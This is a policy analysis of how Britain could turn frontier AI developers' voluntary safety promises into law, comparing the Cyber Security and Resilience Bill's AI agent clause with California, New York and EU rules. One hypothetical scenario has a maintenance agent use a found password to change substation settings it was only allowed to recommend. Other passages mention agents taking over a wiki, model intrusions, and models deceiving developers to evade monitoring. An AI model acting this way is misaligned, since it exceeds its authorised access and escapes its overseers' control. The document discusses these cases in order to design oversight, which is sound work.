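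During those months several members tried to add AI provisions to the Bill. In February Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, proposed that incident reports should say whether an autonomous or adaptive system had failed in a way not previously seen in that sector. His amendment, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), also covered failures caught in time. Eight months later Narayan was still only considering how organisations might report near misses, so the Bill evidently did not yet deal with them properly. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went further with an amendment on emergency powers to shut down data centres and AI systems (*Alex Sobel's amendment*). MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* reported that other senior parliamentarians complained that the Bill did not effectively cover AI at all.

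### What the AI agent clause does

After failing for two years to produce an AI bill, the government then moved quickly. It tabled its own amendment on 19 October, a week after Narayan had said that ministers were considering the matter, and the Lords added it to the Bill on 26 October.

The speed left little time for scrutiny. The Lords committee had finished its line-by-line work on the Bill in early September, so it never examined the clause. A separate Lords committee, which checks the powers ministers seek, had reported in July, before the Bill contained this power. Two days before the Lords debate, Smith complained that it would probably be the only real chance for scrutiny in either House. In fact, the Commons also had a day on the Lords amendments, on 24 November, but one day is not much for Britain's first legal power aimed at AI agents.

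The trigger is a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent, which are probably different situations. An operator has lost control if it cannot stop or correct the agent. It may have lost oversight if it didn't know what the agent was doing, even if it could have stopped the agent at any time. Loss of oversight is likely to be much more common, and it would cover many incidents in which nothing dramatic happened.

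The clause gives ministers a power to make regulations but creates no duties by itself. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government says it wants to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. Much of the important detail is therefore undecided, including how serious a loss of oversight must be before anyone has to report it and which organisations the duties will fall on. The choice of organisations will decide whether the clause matters to frontier developers.

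According to Smith, the clause would give ministers wide latitude to send inspectors into AI companies, test their systems and make developers run their own tests. Ministers could also penalise developers that refused. Smith is a critic and describes the powers at their widest, while the government calls the measure narrow.

As introduced, the Bill set the top penalty under the NIS regime at £17 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the agent regulations used the same scale, a developer with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £800 million.

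Ministers must consult before they make the regulations, and Parliament must approve them. Parliamentary approval is a limited check because Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations as a whole, and it very rarely rejects them. An MP who wanted the regulations to cover developers but exempt small charities, for example, could not amend them and would have to persuade ministers during the consultation.

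The Bill is not yet law. The Commons sent it back to the Lords with amendments, which the Lords are due to consider on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. It can go for royal assent only when both Houses have agreed on a single text. A consultation and a vote on the regulations are still to follow, so duties under the agent clause are very unlikely to apply before 2027.

On 16 November, three weeks after the Lords added the clause, a House of Lords committee on national resilience said that the Bill fell short of the security standards the country needs and urged ministers to widen its scope. The committee, which was worried mainly about Russia, China and Iran, thought that the government "appears complacent" (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

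### Does the Bill reach model developers?

The Bill places no duty on companies for training frontier models, so OpenAI and Anthropic will have no new obligations on that basis when it becomes law. But ministers and regulators could bring a developer under the law later, without another Act, in two ways.

One route, which Smith describes, is the power to designate critical suppliers. On this argument, if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could fall within the regime as a supplier, even if the customer had built its system on an open-weight model.

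The Bill as introduced makes this possible but not easy. A regulator can designate a company only if it supplies goods or services directly to a regulated organisation and relies on computer systems to do so. The regulator must also conclude that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the essential service, and that the disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life.

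A developer that sells access to its model directly to a power company, and runs the model on its own servers, could meet that test if the power company depended on it. But many customers buy a model through a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon, or as part of another firm's software. The reseller is then the direct supplier, not the developer. The link is weaker still with an open-weight model, because the customer may have downloaded the files for free and the developer may not know the customer exists. That is hard to call direct supply, so Smith's open-weight example is the least convincing part of the argument.

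The designation test is also poorly suited to AI safety, because it is based on what would happen if the supplier's systems failed or someone attacked them. A model could be reliable and secure and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could cover even small AI developers. Narayan told MPs in February that size was an imperfect proxy for risk, and that the critical supplier provisions could still bring smaller providers into scope (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026). He was speaking about technology businesses in general, but the reasoning would apply to an AI company with a few hundred staff whose model half the energy sector used.

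The other route is to make regulations under the agent clause. If Smith is right about how far that power extends, ministers could write rules for developers directly, without a regulator designating them first.

The NIS regime already covers some frontier developers, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, because they sell cloud computing services in Britain. Their duties concern the security of those services, not the behaviour of the models that run on them. A lawyer could argue that selling access to a model over the internet is also cloud computing, but the regime was not designed for that.

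The critics are right about what the Bill permits, and the government is right that it isn't a general law on AI companies. Its reach depends on regulations that do not exist yet. Even at its widest, it would be a poor substitute for codifying the Seoul commitments, which are mainly about what a developer does before release. The agent clause deals with what happens after someone has lost track of an agent, and it doesn't require anyone to publish or follow a safety framework.

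### An agent in an electricity network

Suppose a company that distributes electricity to two million homes uses an AI agent, built on an American developer's model, to plan maintenance. The agent is allowed to recommend changes to substation settings but not to make them. One night it finds an engineer's password in an old file, logs in to the control system and changes the settings itself, because that is the quickest way to finish its task. An engineer notices the next morning and reverses the changes, and nobody loses power.

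The network company must report the incident because it operates an essential service. Under the Bill, it would have to notify Ofgem, the energy regulator, within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, with a copy to the National Cyber Security Centre, and send a full report within 72 hours. Under the 2018 regulations it probably would not have had to report, because the electricity supply never failed. The Bill requires a report even without a power cut, because an agent with unauthorised control of substations is a serious breach of security. The company would not have to tell its customers, because that duty covers only data centres, managed service providers and digital services.

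If the control system had rejected the stolen password, the company might have had no duty to report the attempt until regulations under the agent clause required it. In October, Narayan wanted to capture near misses of this kind.

The reporting rule also works only if somebody notices the incident. Anthropic learned in August 2026 that its own model had carried out an intrusion in January, and a power company has far less expertise in spotting intrusions. Operators who do notice an incident may not report it. An MP on the committee examining the Bill told regulators that people in the industry were concerned about low levels of incident reporting and enforcement under the existing regime, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Second sitting)*.

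Ofgem can inspect the network company, as it already can under the 2018 regulations. It could check the agent's permissions, ask why an old file contained a password, and fine the company if its security was inadequate. Ofgem has some relevant expertise, since it sent its director for cyber regulation and artificial intelligence to give evidence on the Bill.

The model's developer, by contrast, has no duty under the Bill to report the incident, open its offices to inspectors or retest the model, unless Ofgem has designated it as a critical supplier or future regulations cover it. It owes the network company whatever their contract provides, which might be help with the investigation or nothing. If the network company bought the agent from a software firm, it may have no contract with the developer.

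This is a problem for a measure meant to discover why such incidents happen. The network company's records would show Ofgem what the agent did, but probably not why. Only the developer could say whether its tests had shown the model using stolen passwords, or whether other customers had reported the same behaviour. If the regulations covered only the network company, the government would miss much of what it says it wants to learn, so ministers will have a strong reason to extend them to developers, even though they now say the measure is narrow.

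The example also depends on where the agent was working. When OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki, they did not affect an essential service. The same loss of control in a developer's laboratory, or on an ordinary business's computers, would probably fall outside the NIS regime too, even if the agent was more capable and the danger greater.

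## How have California, New York and the EU turned similar promises into law?

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that turns some of the developers' voluntary promises into duties, with fines for companies that break them. All three laws apply to the American developers whose models AISI tests. They give Britain working examples to copy, but also give opponents of a British law their best argument, that the companies already have to follow rules elsewhere.

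| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of the most advanced models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations |
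| Who sets the risk threshold | The developer | The developer | The developer, but the Commission can demand more |
| Main documents | Public framework, and a public report with each new model | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Framework and model reports, mainly for the Commission |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
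| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, after an earlier bill failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In the Act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers" were reporting consistently enough to protect the public, so they made the existing practice compulsory.

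The risks SB 53 covers closely resemble national security threats. The full text, GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyber attack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

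The Act requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased model weights, and the use of models inside the company. The Act sets no thresholds itself and requires no particular test. A developer that rarely uses outside testers could probably comply by stating that in its framework.

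SB 53 settles some points that the Seoul commitments left open. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model. If the Act had applied to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model card would have been about three weeks late. Calling the release "experimental" would probably not have exempted it, because the Act exempts only releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model. The computing threshold also makes it harder for a company to decide for itself that a model isn't a frontier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. However, outsiders seldom know how much computing power went into training.

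Developers can still weaken their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This law would therefore also have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, provided it published the change and its reasons on time.

California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and nearly every kind involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody seems to have been hurt in the OpenAI wiki takeover or the Claude intrusions, so unless the models deceived their developers in this way, neither company would have had to report anything to California.

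Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, so bad publicity is probably the larger deterrent. The ban on materially false statements may be more useful than the size of the fine suggests. If a developer misdescribes its compliance with its framework, the attorney general does not have to show that customers bought anything as a result, as a British consumer regulator would. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

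California has no inspectors to check whether companies follow their frameworks. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, *SB 53*. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The state relies instead on what companies publish and what their employees report. Developers may not stop employees who work on these risks from reporting a serious danger or a breach of the Act, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

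### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was tougher in its first draft, which would have banned a developer from releasing a model that it judged to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and announced changes agreed with the legislature. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes it as aligning New York with California.

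The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, no longer contains a ban on release. Of anything in these laws, that ban came closest to the promise in item IV of the Seoul commitments to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Under both state laws as they now stand, releasing a dangerous model is a violation only if it breaks the developer's own framework.

New York improved on California's law in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Wiley Rein (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, calls this a marked departure. The 72 hours start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't delay reporting by drawing out an internal investigation. However, New York uses the same definition of an incident as California, with the same gap.

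The Act also creates a permanent office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication, and large developers share its costs. Large developers must file a statement naming their owners and contacts before they can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years. This filing is a form of registration, but the office does not check that a model is safe before accepting it.

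In May 2026 Senator Gounardes introduced a bill to add third-party verification of developers' compliance. Smith Moses' *S10373* (2026) lists it as still in committee.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates many uses of AI, and one part of it covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the same as frontier models. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a model falls into this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's and there is no minimum revenue, so the EU law can reach smaller companies.

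The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* imposes four duties on these developers. They must:

- evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which is the "red-teaming" that companies promised the White House
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, with adequate cyber security.

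Companies say little in public about how they protect model weights, but in the EU a regulator can ask for the details in confidence.

Article 55 is short and leaves much undefined, including what counts as adequate. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies much of the detail. Independent experts drafted its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the code's working groups. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

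Much of the chapter resembles companies' own safety frameworks. A developer that signs the code writes a framework, defines levels of risk, and reports to the Commission's AI Office before putting a model on the market. It still decides which levels of risk to accept, but has to justify that decision to a regulator. The code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the matter, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

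The EU's penalties are much larger than the American ones. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can impose such a fine on a developer that refuses to give it information or access to a model it wants to evaluate.

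### A company's own words or a duty in law

California and the EU have codified similar practices. A developer's legal obligations in California depend largely on what it chose to write in its framework, whereas in the EU the Act itself sets the obligation and the code is one way to meet it.

Under Californian law, a developer that promises more careful testing takes on greater legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to suggest vaguer wording. For example, if a developer's framework promises that outsiders will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, the developer violates the law by skipping the test once. A rival whose framework promises only to consider outside testing can skip it every time without violating the law.

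Anthropic's documents suggest that this worry is more than theoretical. The company wrote its "frontier compliance framework" for the Californian law, and Nathan Calvin criticised that framework as weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy. The older policy arguably also binds Anthropic in California, since the Act defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. But Anthropic is plainly trying to control which promises a court might enforce by keeping one document for the regulator and another for its ambitions.

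Under the EU's method, both developers in the example would have the same duty to evaluate their models properly, whatever they had written. A developer that rejects the code must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission therefore needs staff who can judge those methods, and companies are less certain what the regulator will accept. California's method needs less expertise, because a court can compare what a company wrote with what it did. It also adapts easily, since developers update their own frameworks as testing improves.

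Neither method is clearly better for every promise. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks works well for procedures, where firms have reasons to differ, but poorly for minimum standards, because the firm that most needs one can write a weaker one into its framework.

### What has happened since the laws took effect

California's law has been in force for eleven months, but outsiders can't yet tell whether companies have reported many critical safety incidents or none. Frameworks and model reports are public. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, as are the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must publish anonymised totals each year, beginning on 1 January 2027. Because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, a low figure would be weak evidence that few serious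 problems had occurred.

Enforcement is even harder to judge. By early December 2026, neither California's attorney general nor the Commission appeared to have announced a fine against a frontier developer under these rules. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, these powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. Before fining a company, the Commission must also send it preliminary findings and hear its reply.

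Most of the big developers have signed the EU's code. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, while xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter. Nine of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have accepted that chapter, including Mistral AI, which had published no safety framework when METR checked in early 2025. Some of the other eleven, such as Nvidia, may have no model that the duties cover.

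Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. Major Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This makes the Commission's job harder, because it has to assess each company's own methods, but Article 55 still binds these companies if their models are on the EU market and meet the test for systemic risk. That is an advantage over the Seoul commitments, which place no obligation on a company that declines to sign.

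### Washington's attempts to override the states

The American laws may not last in their present form. Congress can pass a federal law that overrides, or "pre-empts", state laws, and the Trump administration has wanted this for some time. On 11 December 2025, the president signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court.

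Members of Congress have since drafted at least two bills that would directly override state AI laws. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed doing so for three years. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also have put existing federal AI programmes into law.

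Senate negotiators went further in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would also override state laws, but it would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. That blocking power is stronger than anything California or New York has enacted. Pre-emption therefore does not always mean deregulation, though a federal law with weak duties would leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now.

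Following the November midterm elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but do not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents.

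### Would a British law only duplicate these?

The companies that a British law would mainly target already publish frameworks for California, answer to the European Commission and will soon file statements in New York. Britain gets some of the benefit without passing its own law, because a framework written for California covers a developer's frontier models wherever people use them, and anyone in Britain can read it. Another set of rules would cost the companies money and might lead them to release some models later in Britain, or not at all.

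This is a good argument against making developers write a separate British framework, but a much weaker one against giving British authorities their own rights, because the existing laws give them almost none.

SB 53 allows California to share incident reports with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it mentions no foreign government. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. Those entities might include AISI, but AISI could not demand the reports. The EU must keep what it obtains under Article 55 confidential, and Britain, as a non-member, has no right to see it. Developers may also cut passages from their public documents to protect US national security, and British officials have no right to the full version, even if a missing passage describes a danger to Britain.

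As a partial exception, both state laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For a danger in Manchester, that could in principle be a British authority. But the developer initially decides which authority is appropriate, and the duty applies only once the danger is imminent.

Events in September 2026 tested the duplication argument. SB 53 and the EU's duties were both in force when Anthropic, at Washington's request, declined to submit a model to AISI, but neither law gave AISI grounds to object. Britain would also have no say if Congress replaced the state laws with something weaker.

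A British law could avoid most of the duplication by adapting a rule from New York, where developers that report incidents under an approved federal standard need not prepare a second report for the state but must send New York's office a copy at the same time. Britain could similarly accept a framework or incident report written for California or the EU, while requiring the developer to send it unredacted to a British regulator and answer questions about it. This would add little paperwork. Companies could fairly object that each extra copy of a sensitive risk assessment increases the risk of a leak or theft, so the regulator would need to be able to keep the documents secure.

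Copies of documents would not give AISI early access to new models. None of the three laws requires developers to submit every new frontier model for government testing before release. EU law comes closest, since the Commission can demand access to a model for an evaluation and fine a company that refuses. A British duty of pre-deployment testing would go further than all three laws, so its supporters cannot cite them as evidence that it would work.

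## Which promises could become legal duties, and for which developers?

Parliament could turn nearly all of the developers' promises into duties, but it would have to reword them. Duties to publish documents, report incidents and assess risk need little more than definitions and deadlines. Duties on thresholds, safeguards and stopping are harder to write, because someone other than the developer must be able to judge whether the developer's decisions were right.

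In 2024, the Tony Blair Institute convened academics and companies to advise on the short bill ministers were planning. Its paper, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, calls the Seoul commitments sensible but warns that not all of them would be easy to turn into law. Schuett and colleagues are more confident and think legislation could be at least as specific as the commitments. Both may be right, since legislators could easily write an Act as loose as the Seoul text, but it would be hard to enforce.

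### The promises one by one

The promise to publish is the easiest to turn into a legal duty. The main weakness of the Seoul wording is that each company decides what is too risky or commercially sensitive to publish. A statute would have to list what a framework and a model report must contain, set a publication deadline, such as the day of release, and make clear that "experimental" public releases count. Developers could still cut sensitive passages if they gave a regulator the full version and a reason for each cut. Schuett and colleagues think reporting rules can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to hold information back.

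Incident reporting would be mostly a new duty. The Seoul signatories agreed only to "work toward information sharing" and did not mention incidents. A statute would have to define an incident, name who receives the report and set when the reporting deadline starts to run. A definition that requires death or injury would miss most of what went wrong in 2026. Much of it would be covered if developers also had to report when a model gets into a system without permission or when they find that one of their safeguards had not been working. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters would then have been reportable. If the deadline runs only from when a company learns of an incident, companies that don't look for incidents have an advantage, so the statute would also need to require developers to keep logs and search them.

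The risk assessment commitment is weak because it calls for testing before and during training only "as appropriate". A statute could instead require assessment before a large training run, before staff start using the model, before release and after any major upgrade. It could also list the risks to assess, but it should probably not name the tests. A model may have abilities that appear only with the right prompts, tools or extra training, and Schuett and colleagues point out that the best way to draw them out differs between models and that the developer's own staff usually know it best. The law could require developers to make a serious attempt to find everything the model can do through testing, and to keep a record of how they ran the tests.

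Making outside testing a legal duty would require more decisions. The companies promised to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", so a company that used no outsiders could keep the promise by saying so. A statute would have to specify whether outside testing is compulsory, who picks the testers, how long they get and whether the developer can veto what they publish, as Anthropic could with METR's review in October. It would also have to specify how much access to the model they get. The Tony Blair Institute notes that some tests may need access to the weights or training data, and wants a clear justification for such access.

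The companies also promised "robust" security for unreleased model weights, without saying what kind of attacker it should stop. Defences that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service, so a statute would have to specify the kind of attacker. Officials could then set out the required controls, confidentially if necessary. Government may know more than the companies here, because security agencies have long experience of state attackers.

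A developer cannot secure model weights that it gives away, and nobody can undo their release, so the law would need a separate test for releasing open-weight models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the need for stronger safeguards on irreversible release among ten gaps in British law. The Tony Blair Institute said in 2024 that open release had done more good than harm so far, and that any restriction would need strong evidence.

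Under the Seoul text, companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. But a company may define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by where people will use the model. Two companies' thresholds for biological weapons can therefore be impossible to compare. A statute would have to name the risks that need a threshold and require each threshold to be measurable.

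The companies promised only to "articulate" how they would identify and apply safeguards, which they can do without applying any. A legal duty would require safeguards to be in place before release, require someone to try to defeat them, and set a deadline for fixing any that fail. It should not prescribe the technique. In 2024 most developers trained models to refuse harmful requests by having people rate the models' answers, but newer research already suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might work better. Schuett and colleagues would therefore specify the result, such as a certain level of resistance to "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

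### Principles or detailed rules

A rule specifies the action a developer must take, such as running a named test before release. A principle specifies the result, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, and leaves the method to the developer. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking.

Schuett and colleagues would place each duty separately on a scale from specific rules to broad principles, depending on how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, and how closely the company's interests match the public's. They put reporting near the rules end, the security of model weights in the middle, and testing, safeguards and safety frameworks near the principles end. They expect the law to become more detailed as good practice settles, although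 American nuclear regulation went the other way. Its early, specific requirements were burdensome and did not prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island, and regulators moved towards principles from the 1990s.

Ritchie and colleagues apply this approach to Britain and suggest three broad duties. Developers would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft, and give relevant information to regulators, users and the businesses that build on their models.

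The case for principles depends on close supervision. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, but admit that this could support either principles or rules, since a company might exploit a vague principle or game a precise rule. They would therefore pair principles with a regulator that can obtain information and correct bad practice, and suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Britain has no such regulator, so for now a duty to keep risk "acceptable" would leave each developer to judge its own compliance, much as the Seoul commitments do.

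A mixture of rules and principles is therefore the sensible choice. Parliament could write firm rules on publishing and reporting straight away, because almost any competent official could check compliance. Principles on testing and safeguards would have to wait until there are officials who can tell a good test from a poor one.

### Safety cases

A developer also needs a way to show that it has complied with a principle. British regulators in other dangerous industries often ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), operators of nuclear sites, petrochemical plants and railways have to produce safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it buys.

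A safety case has four parts, which the same paper illustrates with an imaginary frontier model:

- The scope describes the model and how people will use it. In the illustration, anyone with a free account can use the model, and a second AI system flags suspected misuse to staff.
- The objective says what "safe enough" means. The illustration rules out a yearly chance of one in ten million or more that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people.
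- The argument explains why the model meets the objective, for example because it cannot do any of the things that would make such an event possible.
- The evidence includes test results, reports from outside testers and forecasts of how much better the model could get after release.

Nobody can measure a chance of one in ten million by testing a model. The number is useful because the developer must explain how its test results support such a strong claim, and a reviewer can then attack the weakest step in that explanation. Buhl and colleagues stress that, besides proving it complies with a safety framework, the developer would have to justify the framework by showing why a model below its thresholds is safe.

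Most early safety cases for AI would have argued that the model was not capable enough to do serious harm. That argument is becoming harder to make. Anthropic could no longer rely on it for biological weapons by May 2025, though METR still accepted a version of it for misalignment in October 2026. A developer that can't use this argument has to prove that its safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues said in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

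Practitioners in other industries mostly think safety cases work, but there is little hard evidence that they do, and critics say they can create false confidence. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A company keen to release a new model could easily make the same assumption.

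The remedy is a reviewer who starts from the opposite assumption, which takes skilled staff and time. Buhl and colleagues offer a less demanding way to begin, in which developers would have to submit safety cases but the government could not block a release. Officials would learn to read safety cases before anything depended on their judgement. This would suit Britain as a first stage, as long as it had an end date.

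### Drafting the duty to stop

The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model is the most valuable one and the hardest to draft as a legal duty. The companies agreed that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards "cannot be applied" to keep its risk below the threshold. A court would struggle to decide what counts as extreme, or whether a safeguard "cannot" be applied when it is merely slow or expensive. A duty not to "develop" the model would also come too late if the developer discovered the danger only after training it.

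A workable clause might read:

> (1) A frontier developer must not deploy a frontier model unless it has reasonable grounds, set out in a safety case, to conclude that the model's remaining risk is below every applicable threshold.
>
> (2) The applicable thresholds are those in the safety framework that the developer had in force when it began testing the model, and any stricter ones in regulations.
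>
> (3) "Deploy" includes use by the developer's own staff or systems, except use necessary to test the model or make it safer.
>
> (4) Until the developer can meet subsection (1), it must keep the model's weights secure and must not train the model further except to make it safer.
>
> (5) It is no defence that a competitor has released a similar model.

Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as too dangerous if novices using it complete at least twice as many steps towards making a pathogen as those using a search engine. In a trial with twenty steps, the search engine group completes four on average and the model group nine. The developer adds filters. Its own testers fail to get past them in two weeks, but an outside team succeeds in four days. By then the company's engineers have been using the model in their daily work for two months. The developer decides that its filters are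 good enough and releases the model.

Whether it has broken the law depends on four choices.

| Choice | Looser version | Stricter version | Effect on this release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The developer alone | The developer, above a minimum in regulations | Under the looser version, the developer could have set its threshold at three times as many steps, and the model would not have reached it |
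| What evidence counts | The developer's own tests | Outside tests as well | The outside team's success counts only under the stricter version |
| Whether internal use counts | Public release only | Use by staff too | The engineers' two months of use is a breach only under the stricter version |
| What standard of care applies | Honest belief | Reasonable grounds | A sincere but careless decision is lawful under the looser version |

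The draft clause takes the stricter version of all four, though it leaves the details of outside testing to the rules on safety cases. A fair objection to covering internal use is that a company's engineers are unlikely to be making pathogens, so for that risk the two months probably did little harm. For theft and loss of control, however, a model can be dangerous as soon as the company starts using it internally. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists internal deployment, training and containment as a gap. A narrower clause could cover internal use only for theft and loss of control.

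The standard of care matters most. The Seoul text depends on what the companies themselves "assess", which is close to a test of honest belief. A stricter law could punish a developer whenever the risk was above the threshold, however careful it had been, but nobody can measure the risk exactly, so a court might not know until after a disaster. British workplace safety law takes a middle position. Employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and an employer in court has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. That standard lets a company weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk, whereas the Seoul promise has no exception for cost. Requiring a developer to prove that it had "reasonable grounds" for its assessment would fit the promise better.

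Subsection (2) deals with frameworks that change while a model is in testing. Anthropic's version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company lists three more by 26 May. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a paper on AI safety, cites a fifth that took effect on 8 July. A model that Anthropic began testing in March and released in June would have fallen under four versions. Fixing the version at the start of testing stops a developer from loosening a threshold after a model has crossed it. It could also bind a developer to a badly designed threshold, so the law would need to allow corrections with a regulator's consent.

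Subsection (5) is there because competition has already weakened this promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

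The clause would be hardest to meet for developers of open-weight models. Unlike a company that runs a model on its own servers, they cannot withdraw a model if new evidence undermines its safety case, and users can remove its safeguards. The safety case would therefore have to hold permanently and without any safeguards, which might be impossible for a very capable model.

### Rewarding the companies that promise least

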